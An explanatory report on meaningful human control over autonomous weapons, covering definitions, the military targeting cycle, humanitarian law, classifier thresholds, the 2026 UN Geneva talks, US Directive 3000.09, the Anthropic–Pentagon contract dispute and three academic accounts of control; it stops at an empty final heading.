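# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and the effect of machine-generated knowledge on human concepts

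## Autonomous weapons, target selection and the idea of human control

An autonomous weapon system uses sensor data to select and attack targets after a person has activated it, without a human choosing each target. One such weapon, the US Navy's Phalanx, entered service in 1980, as Sari, a professor of international law, recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It is a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles with no input from the crew during the engagement. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against objects such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and more kinds of places.

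Many states, lawyers and campaigners hold that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate. They disagree about how much knowledge, time, power and responsibility a person needs before an attack counts as that person's decision. Governments are also divided over whether to write new binding rules or rely on existing law, according to an A News report on a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026.

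### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. When the readings match a target profile (the sensor signals or data features that the system treats as marking a target), the weapon applies force. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

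Autonomous weapons don't require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts even landmines as crude examples. Sari disagrees about mines because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and doesn't choose between possible targets. A clearer case is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to an area chosen in advance, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation. People chose the category of target, enemy radars, and compiled the library, but the machine finds the particular radar to attack.

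A remotely piloted drone is different because a person watching its video feed decides on each strike. The drone may navigate by itself, but under the ICRC's definition, autonomy in navigation does not make a weapon autonomous. US policy uses the term "semi-autonomous" for a class of weapons between remotely piloted and autonomous ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these weapons engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous, since a person picks the target and the missile steers itself to it.

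The distinction is subtle because "a group of targets" might mean three particular trucks or every truck of a certain type. The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons addressed this point on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon if the people planning the attack have named only a category of target and the system determines which members to attack, but not if they have themselves picked out the particular formation it strikes. A United States submission to the UN explains that the US definition, too, includes systems that an operator watches and can override.

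A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but applies no force itself, leaving the decision to attack to a human. The distinction matters legally because the law on weapons covers autonomous weapons directly, while the ICRC leaves decision-support systems out of its analysis. The two can be technically similar, since the same matching of data to a profile may trigger a warhead in one system and put a marker on an analyst's screen in another. Sari notes that in some uses the human only confirms what the software has produced.

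### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe the human role in using these weapons by its position relative to a "loop", a cycle of decision and action. Human Rights Watch set out three positions in 2012, which DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, quotes in *The End of the Loop* (2026). With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input.

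DiNapoli wants the US military to drop labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". Which label applies depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only keeping a distance from the car ahead. A more serious problem is that the labels set no standard for what the person knows or does. Someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is in the loop, and so is someone who has studied the target for a week. DiNapoli's military example is the C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the task as simply pressing the button that authorises the weapon.

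The idea of a human in the loop also draws attention to the person operating the machine and away from its designers, whose earlier choices can shape the outcome. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy first blamed the crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

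DiNapoli grants that the loop may suit isolated, well-defined decisions. The labels are useful for indicating whether the weapon will fire if the person does nothing, but they leave out what the person had seen and who had decided beforehand what would appear on the screen. Finding that out requires looking at the whole process by which an armed force selects a target.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces call this process the targeting cycle. It runs from setting aims, through finding, checking and approving targets, to attack and assessment. NATO's version has six phases, which overlap in practice. Ekelhof (2018) describes it in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drawing on doctrine, courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. As an example, suppose an enemy army has taken over a haulage company's vehicle depot on the edge of a town and now parks and repairs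 its supply trucks there.

Before the cycle begins, NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as military supplies and storage facilities. In phase 1 the commander turns political aims into military tasks, in this case slowing the flow of supplies to the front. Nobody has mentioned the depot yet, but the council has already approved the category of target it will fall under.

Phase 2, target development, takes the most work. Analysts study how the enemy's supply system fits together and which parts matter, and this can take months. Software can label objects in drone video, for instance as trucks; the US programme Project Maven began with such video. Software can also match a site's signals against a profile, or score the depot against other candidates. Staff then vet the intelligence by checking that it is correct and recent, and validate the target by checking that striking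 it would be lawful and serve the commander's aim. If the depot passes, they nominate and rank it, and the commander decides whether it goes on the prioritised list. Sari regards judging the credibility of intelligence as hard to automate, although some tools help by checking one source of data against another.

In phase 3, planners match a weapon to the target. One program estimates how effective a given weapon would be against the workshop, and another estimates the damage to the flats across the road. Both estimates can inform a recommendation to the commander, who in phase 4 gives final approval and assigns the depot to a unit, such as an air squadron.

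In phase 5, the squadron plans and carries out the strike. Its crew must positively identify the place in front of them as the depot that the staff validated. If the commander sends an autonomous weapon instead, the weapon searches an area in this phase and matches what it detects against a profile that people supplied. In phase 6, assessment, analysts judge what the strike achieved, perhaps with software that labels vehicles as damaged or intact. Their findings go back into phase 1.

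An unexpected target, such as a convoy, goes through a faster version of this process called dynamic targeting, which involves the same kinds of checks but often in less detail.

Sari describes the targeting cycle as a series of filters, each of which shrinks the pool of candidates. On this view, an autonomous weapon "selects its targets" only at the last filters, because people have already applied the earlier ones. This gives some reasonable support to defenders of military autonomy, but Ekelhof draws a more worrying conclusion from similar material. By one estimate, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, which arguments about weapon release mostly leave out. Software that determines which data these staff see may therefore influence the choice of target as much as software that releases a weapon.

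### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to the strike on the depot whatever weapon is used. Three of its rules matter most, and each requires a judgement.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature. A haulage yard that an army uses as a depot meets it only through that use, and stops meeting it once the army leaves. The ICRC considers targets that qualify only through their use badly suited to a fixed profile, because a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy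 soldiers have taken over could also strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Lawful targets are even harder to identify when they are people. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who is helping the enemy loses protection for as long as the participation lasts, but one who wants to sell the weapons remains protected, even though a camera might record the same movements in both cases.

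Proportionality forbids an attack from which the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Someone has to estimate the harm and the advantage beforehand and weigh them against each other, although they have no common unit. A program may forecast that an attack on a depot will kill four people in the flats nearby, but judging whether four deaths are excessive for a week's delay in enemy supplies is a different kind of task from forecasting them.

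Precautions in attack include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and taking feasible steps to spare civilians. For the depot, that might mean a second reconnaissance flight or a strike at night, when the streets are empty.

The ICRC holds that when a weapon will find its target later, a person must do this verifying before activating it. The user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful, which is feasible only under tight limits on targets, place and time. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, and that nobody can fully meet it before that target has been identified. Sari's reading fits the wording of the rule, which is about verifying targets rather than types of target. It also implies that if the weapon alone finds the target,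 some of the verifying takes place inside the machine, a consequence the ICRC resists.

### How a classifier produces a label

Many of the labels in the targeting cycle come from classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. To build one, people first choose the categories, such as "military truck" and "civilian truck". Annotators then label thousands of example images, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new image a score, perhaps 0.83 for "military truck". Someone also sets the threshold score for marking a truck on the screen. If the threshold is 0.8, this truck gets a red box, but a truck that scores 0.79 does not.

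The score often isn't a probability, although it looks like one. It should be read as one only if testers have found that about 83 in 100 images scoring about 0.83 showed military trucks, and only while new images resemble the ones they tested.

Some invented numbers show what the threshold does. Let a region contain 100 military trucks and 10,000 civilian ones. At a low threshold the classifier flags 90 per cent of the military trucks and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. The share of flags that are correct is then

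90 / (90 + 500) ≈ 15 per cent,

so about five in six red boxes sit on civilian vehicles, even though the classifier handles 95 per cent of civilian trucks correctly. At a higher threshold it might flag 60 per cent of the military trucks and 0.5 per cent of the civilian ones. Now 60 of 110 flags are correct, about 55 per cent, and 40 military trucks go unmarked. Choosing between these settings means deciding which mistake is worse. An engineer or a commander may make that choice months before the operator sits down.

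A classifier's categories are set before an operator uses it. If it can label trucks only as military or civilian, it has no category for a bakery van that the army sometimes borrows, and will score the van on those two. If annotators labelled every truck photographed near a barracks as military, the finished program will tend to reproduce their rule, and the operator will see the label but not the rule behind it. Ekelhof raised this problem in 2018, asking which labels the software applies and how it presents them to the human, with examples including "weapon", "combatant" and "hostile intent". The operator can receive "weapon" and "hostile intent" as the same sort of label, even though a camera can record a weapon's shape while intent has to be inferred by a person.

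Labels, scores, predictions and rankings of this sort are machine-generated knowledge when people use them as facts about the world. The operator who uses them already has concepts, which are the criteria by which a person sorts things, for example into "civilian" and "fighter". An analyst who works with red boxes for a year may be wrong about one truck, or may come to accept the boxes without forming a view, but neither means that the analyst's idea of a military truck has changed. Concept change would be a lasting shift in the criteria themselves.

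This raises the questions of what people must know and be able to do for their control over an attack to be meaningful, and whether that control stays meaningful when a machine supplies the categories they use to judge.

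## The rules: the United Nations talks and the US directive

### From a campaign paper to the Geneva talks

Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what people must know and be able to do before their control over an attack counts as meaningful. Righetti et al. (2018) credit the group Article 36 with the first use of the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2013, when the British government was promising that humans would always control its weapons, the group asked what this control would consist of and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

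The words "individual attacks" make the demand strict. A commander who approves a week of operations controls the operations, but may know nothing about a particular strike. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a paper from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic for the 2016 UN talks, also applied the demand to individual attacks. The word "meaningful" is much looser. It rules out a person who presses a button without knowing what the target is, but doesn't specify how much more that person needs. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later split the phrase into elements, such as predictable technology and time to intervene.

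Campaigners took the phrase to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. By the end of 2017, according to Righetti et al., 22 states wanted a ban, while Russia, the United States and Israel thought existing law was enough. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few objectors can stop a proposal that most members want.

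In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. One of their main points is that people cannot delegate responsibility to machines, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of US policy. In 2023 the treaty's members gave the group the more specific task of formulating "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered proposals into a draft known as the rolling text.

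That draft dropped the word "meaningful" and used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. In den Bosch asked states whether "context-appropriate" meant that a person could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, a person who set the limits of an individual attack hours earlier could count as controlling it. Campaigners noticed the change, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side meeting at the final session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

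### What the experts agreed in September 2026

All 128 members of the treaty accepted the group's final report on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The chair explained that the report's definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, according to the United Nations transcript of that evening.

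The central clause requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. This wording comes from In den Bosch's summary at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The word order resulted from a long argument. The GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) had put judgement first in its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), and "human" applied to both nouns. The chair reversed the nouns in the final week, so "human" now comes only before "judgment".

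The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one day's debate, shows why delegates cared about the wording. Israel's delegate said that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Pakistan's delegate replied that people take all of these measures, since they limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. The delegate added that writing "control" alone would suggest that a machine could control itself.

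This worry was plausible. In the same debate, Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point after which its user can no longer call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still abort it. That might well save lives, but it would also be control without any person taking part at that moment, which Pakistan wanted the text to exclude.

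#### Control before the attack or during it

A second dispute concerned timing. The chair proposed a sentence under which people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Suppose a commander studies a valley, concludes that a lawful attack is likely, and launches a weapon to search the valley for rocket launchers for six hours. Under the proposed sentence, this determination might be enough even if a column of refugees enters the valley in the third hour.

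Norway's delegate objected that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, and so a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate replied that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the Irish wording didn't demand constant control, only that someone be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for one.

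Pakistan's delegate distinguished most sharply between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. The United States had suggested that people give effect to their judgement through direct or indirect control, including measures taken beforehand. The delegate argued that if this means only that personnel act with care, a diligent commander meets the standard "whatever the system was capable of doing". In the valley, a commander with no radio link to the weapon can be careful but still lack the capacity to act.

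Israel, by contrast, objected that even requiring a human determination for each use went further than the law. Some of these differences remained after the report was adopted. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control at every phase.

#### The measures

The drafts also listed measures for putting control and judgement into practice. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, describes four of them.

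The first is a responsible chain of command, so that a human assesses whether an attack meets legal obligations. The draft did not specify which human, or how close to the attack the assessment must be. The second is a set of limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of the weapon's use, but the draft gave no figures. The December draft also listed a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself, but the chair removed it in the last week. Norway's delegate wanted it back, because a weapon that needs new permission after, for example, three attacks gives its commander a regular chance to check the results. Denmark's delegate welcomed the deletion.

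Under the third measure, only a human may change the weapon's targets and mission parameters. The December draft mentions real-time machine learning in this measure. Without this rule, a weapon that learned during its mission might widen its own target profile from "rocket launcher" to "long vehicle" and attack a category the commander had not approved. The rule therefore partly protects the concept of a target that people started with. It does not address where that concept came from, and a commander can approve a profile that software derived from data. The fourth measure is a way to deactivate the weapon, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself.

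Delegates disagreed about whether states must take all these measures. The ICRC's delegate called them a minimum that armies already observe with existing weapons. Israel's delegate described them as practical tools that may suit some circumstances, and Canada's did not think states were obliged to take all of them.

#### What users must understand

According to in den Bosch's summary, the adopted report also requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances can be understood. *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that earlier drafts also referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but that the final version did not. Human Rights Watch, which published the report, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The chair had acknowledged that some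 delegations did not regard these four concepts as agreed legal terms.

The loss of explainability matters because a commander may understand that a weapon attacks rocket launchers in a valley, and may know from tests how often it errs, without being able to discover why it classed a particular lorry as a launcher. References to design and development were also cut, which removes attention from the stage when people choose a classifier's categories and thresholds. An operator cannot easily revisit those decisions later. Human Rights Watch also regrets that the report refers only to the law of armed conflict, leaving out other international law and ethical considerations.

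The December draft has one line on automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It says states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but it names no particular measure, such as a minimum time for each decision or a second source that the operator must consult. Nearby lines call for understandable interfaces and for training in a system's limitations, which could both help. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Armenia's delegate still welcomed safeguards on bias in the revised draft, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the final cuts.

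Even a stronger line would have limited reach. The report covers only weapons that attack by themselves, so it excludes an analyst who spends all day with recommended targets, although experiments have found automation bias in people who work with computer advice. The December draft also has no clause about an operator whose idea of a military truck has gradually shifted to match the software's classifications.

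### The Red Cross's bans and limits

The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but thought it mostly restated existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) sets out two additions.

One proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents persons. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain lawful, even though tanks have crews, because its target profile represents vehicles. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

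The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It would exclude objects that qualify only through their use, such as a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers, because they may be civilian again by the time of the strike. Earlier drafts contained a limit of this kind, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

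These proposals would keep two difficult categories, "fighter" and "object in military use", out of the weapon's profile. The ICRC is less strict about other weapons. Its delegate told the group in September that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC would also prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict.

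An army might reasonably object that a ban on targeting people would forbid some lawful attacks, for instance on soldiers in a trench with no civilians for miles. The ICRC bases its case on the risk that weapons designed for such settings will be used in towns. It is proposing a rule that existing law does not contain.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The September report left the next step to the treaty's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed that the conference start negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks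 extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press.

Support was broad, although the published totals measure different things. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, including a majority (70) of the treaty's 128 members. By November, more than 100 states wanted a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing the Guardian. The largest figure, 163, is the number of states that backed an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

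Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had argued that existing law fully covers these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for further limits, and that the weapons could even reduce the harm from war. The delegate called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. LB.ua reports that Russia also dragged out the proceedings in Geneva.

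The conference ran through its last night and ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the participants settled on "develop". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That form could be a binding protocol.

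Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while admitting that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because governments have agreed to write a text after years of disputing whether to do so, but they may spend two years on it and then disagree over whether it should be binding. Austria's delegate had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues. Until the group finishes, the treaty places no new restriction on autonomous weapons, and the main limits remain existing international law and the rules each state sets for its own forces.

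### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgement

The best-known national rule is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In May 2026, the Lieber Institute still described the 2023 version as the foundation of US policy. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service notes, contrary to a number of news reports.

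The directive also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, tests under realistic conditions and legal reviews. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These requirements limit what reaches the battlefield and show that the department takes reliability seriously in its own weapons, although the word was dropped from the Geneva report.

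The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In the Lieber Institute's example, a system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles in search of a target) over a city. US delegates argue that no single threshold could suit both. They add that fixed standards would hold back American forces against adversaries who ignore those standards, and that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions.

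The United States made a further argument against the word "control" in a 2018 working paper for the expert group. An operator who controls every function of a weapon may still reflexively approve each strike it recommends, exercising almost no judgement. A commander may exercise a great deal of judgement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but have no control over it after launch. If judgement makes an attack a human decision, a rule about control regulates the wrong thing. The US delegation accordingly rejected "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

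The argument works against any rule that requires only that a person can operate the machine. DiNapoli's soldier who presses a button when a red light comes on has that kind of control. The argument works less well against Article 36's phrase, because the word "meaningful" was there to exclude such a person. It also shows only that control is not enough for judgement. Someone who recognises a mistake after launch has judged well, but the judgement changes nothing if they cannot stop the weapon. Norway and Pakistan made much the same point in Geneva when they asked that people remain able to act on their decisions.

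Critics also reply that "appropriate" sets no minimum. A unit that spends ten minutes on each recommended target and a unit that spends ten seconds can both call their level of judgement appropriate, and an outsider cannot show from the wording alone that either is wrong. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that oversight in current wars often satisfies a human-in-the-loop requirement in name while incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine it. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) predicts that supervision under realistic conditions will become rubber-stamping. The Lieber Institute's analysis, which is otherwise sympathetic to the US position, reaches a similar conclusion from reports of hurried approvals in Gaza, though it notes that US doctrine differs. It recommends minimum review procedures, more explainable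 systems and stricter control for high-risk functions.

Courts and armies have managed to use the rule of proportionality, which forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number, so vagueness alone is not a decisive objection. But proportionality binds states from outside, whereas the Department of Defense wrote the directive, applies it and can rewrite it. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, wants the department to adopt meaningful human control as its standard.

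### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to have its contract with the US military rule out the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The military was using Claude in several places, including inside the Maven targeting software. The Pentagon resisted the restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute's analysis.

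Both sides explained their positions publicly in late February. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers. He did not oppose them on principle and said they might one day prove critical for national defence. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions.

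Both sides said they wanted much the same thing on autonomous weapons for the time being, but they disagreed about who should decide when that changes. US policy permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "any lawful use" would let the department decide, under a directive it can revise. Anthropic's clause would have required the company's agreement as well. The Pentagon has a reasonable point that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights. Anthropic could answer that a manufacturer knows its product's failures and need not sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. OpenAI, a rival company, reached an agreement with the Pentagon that referred to existing policy requirements for human control, so that agreement also depends on what "appropriate" means.

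Anthropic's proposed limit was narrower than the ICRC's in one respect, because it depended on the reliability of current models, while the ICRC would prohibit autonomous attacks on people "in all circumstances". Like the Geneva report, Anthropic's limit covered only fully autonomous weapons, so it did not apply to a model that ranks targets for a human to approve, however quickly the human approves them.

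## Three accounts of what makes human control meaningful

Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" most often complain that it is vague. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, considers the standard useless until someone refines it, and proposes judging each weapon by time, geography and discernment. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful" to stress deliberate and conscious judgement. Article 36 (2016) had already answered such complaints by arguing that words such as "appropriate" or "sufficient" leave the same questions open, and that "meaningful" mainly signals that people still have to define the control they need.

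An invented example helps to compare three detailed attempts to define meaningful human control. Suppose a commander wants to clear a route for aircraft over farmland covered by enemy air-defence radars, and launches a loitering munition over an area ten kilometres square. For 30 minutes the munition circles, compares each radar signal with a library of enemy signatures, and dives at the first match. It carries one warhead and has no radio link, because the enemy would jam one. An hour before launch, a drone photographed two truck-mounted radars in open fields and, a few kilometres away, a village with a school. During the 30-minute flight, a crew could drive one of those radars to the school and switch it on again.

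### Conditions on the weapon, the user and the organisation

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), start from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have meaningful control. These premises do not settle the cases in between.

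Roff and Moyes then list conditions that increase control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it behaves as expected within known limits, fails gracefully, and lets an operator find out why it did something. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works and the context in which it will operate. A person must start the weapon while the information about the context is still relevant, and there must be a way to intervene in time. Identifiable people must also be accountable for the result and know this beforehand.

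The intervention condition is looser than it sounds, because another system or process may intervene, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. Roff and Moyes are much stricter about human judgement. They require someone at the tactical level to make a legal judgement about each attack, which orders from higher up cannot replace. They worry that armies will stretch the word "attack" until one approval covers strikes across a whole region, and they want the control requirement to prevent this. But they admit that nobody has settled how far apart two strikes must be to count as separate attacks.

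The radar munition does well on the technology, since engineers can test a comparison with a fixed library fairly thoroughly. It also has only one warhead, so the launch covers one attack. A drone with four missiles would need a new order before each further attack. The munition is weakest on context, because the photographs are an hour old at launch and ninety minutes old by the end of the flight, and they can be wrong if a radar has moved. Roff and Moyes would probably want newer photographs, a smaller area or a shorter flight, and a way to abort. They leave it to politics to decide how much is enough, so two governments could apply the list honestly and disagree about the same launch.

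### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to go, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's, so the process isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process, and they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

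They call the first "tracking": the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. To test this, they ask what would have happened if the facts had been different, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method for detecting children at a target must correctly indicate whether children are present across a wide range of situations. One of their examples is a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies very well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Their military example is an Exocet missile fired by an Argentine crew in the Falklands War, which a British naval system reportedly classed as friendly because allies used that type of missile.

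The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame that person for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This case fails the condition because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

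The munition over farmland fails the tracking condition because it would dive at the radar even if there were a school next to it, which is a strong reason to hold off. A signature match is a little like the snow in the wolf photographs. It usually accompanies a lawful target but isn't enough to make a strike lawful. The commander can fix the tracking failure without changing the munition, because tracking also depends on the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and a commander could similarly choose an area without villages. Tracing would then require the commander to know that the munition cannot detect a school, and to accept the blame if it hits one.

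Suppose the commander knows that the radar is beside the school and launches anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly misuses a weapon in this way still has meaningful control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and it is clear who is to blame. In their view, control is necessary for an attack to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient.

### Three roles and five levels

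*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) derives three roles for the human from the moral and legal objections to autonomous weapons. As a fail-safe, the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. As the bearer of accountability, the person knows enough about the attack and has enough influence over it for a court to convict them if it is a crime. As a moral agent, the person decides whether to take life, because Amoroso and Tamburrini think human dignity requires a human to make that decision. On their account, control is meaningful only if humans fill all three roles.

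The amount of control this takes varies with the weapon and the place. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, but a supervising person can veto the attack.
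5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals that people set beforehand.

If-then rules would assign each weapon to a level based on what it does, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then level 4 is acceptable. States would have to agree on each rule, and any weapon not covered by an agreed rule would need level 1 or 2.

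The radar munition operates at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a person clearly still chooses the target. Half an hour over a hundred square kilometres is hardly that tight, and they treat loitering as a reason for more control. Adding a radio link so that an operator could veto an attack would not be enough, because that is level 4, which they would allow only for defensive weapons against objects. Level 3 might be enough if staff had validated the two radars in advance and an operator confirmed that nothing relevant had changed.

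They find some support for this strictness in the history of the Brimstone, a British missile that can search a designated box for targets. An early version worked only in this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let people pick targets with a laser.

The restrictive default has drawbacks. An enemy can jam the link that carries an approval, and a radar crew can switch off its radar before the approval arrives. Exceptions also depend on consensus between states, so one government could block an exception that almost nobody else opposes, such as one for ship-defence guns. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the default as a precaution, because commanders often cannot predict how a complex weapon will behave in disorderly surroundings.

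### Why the verdicts differ

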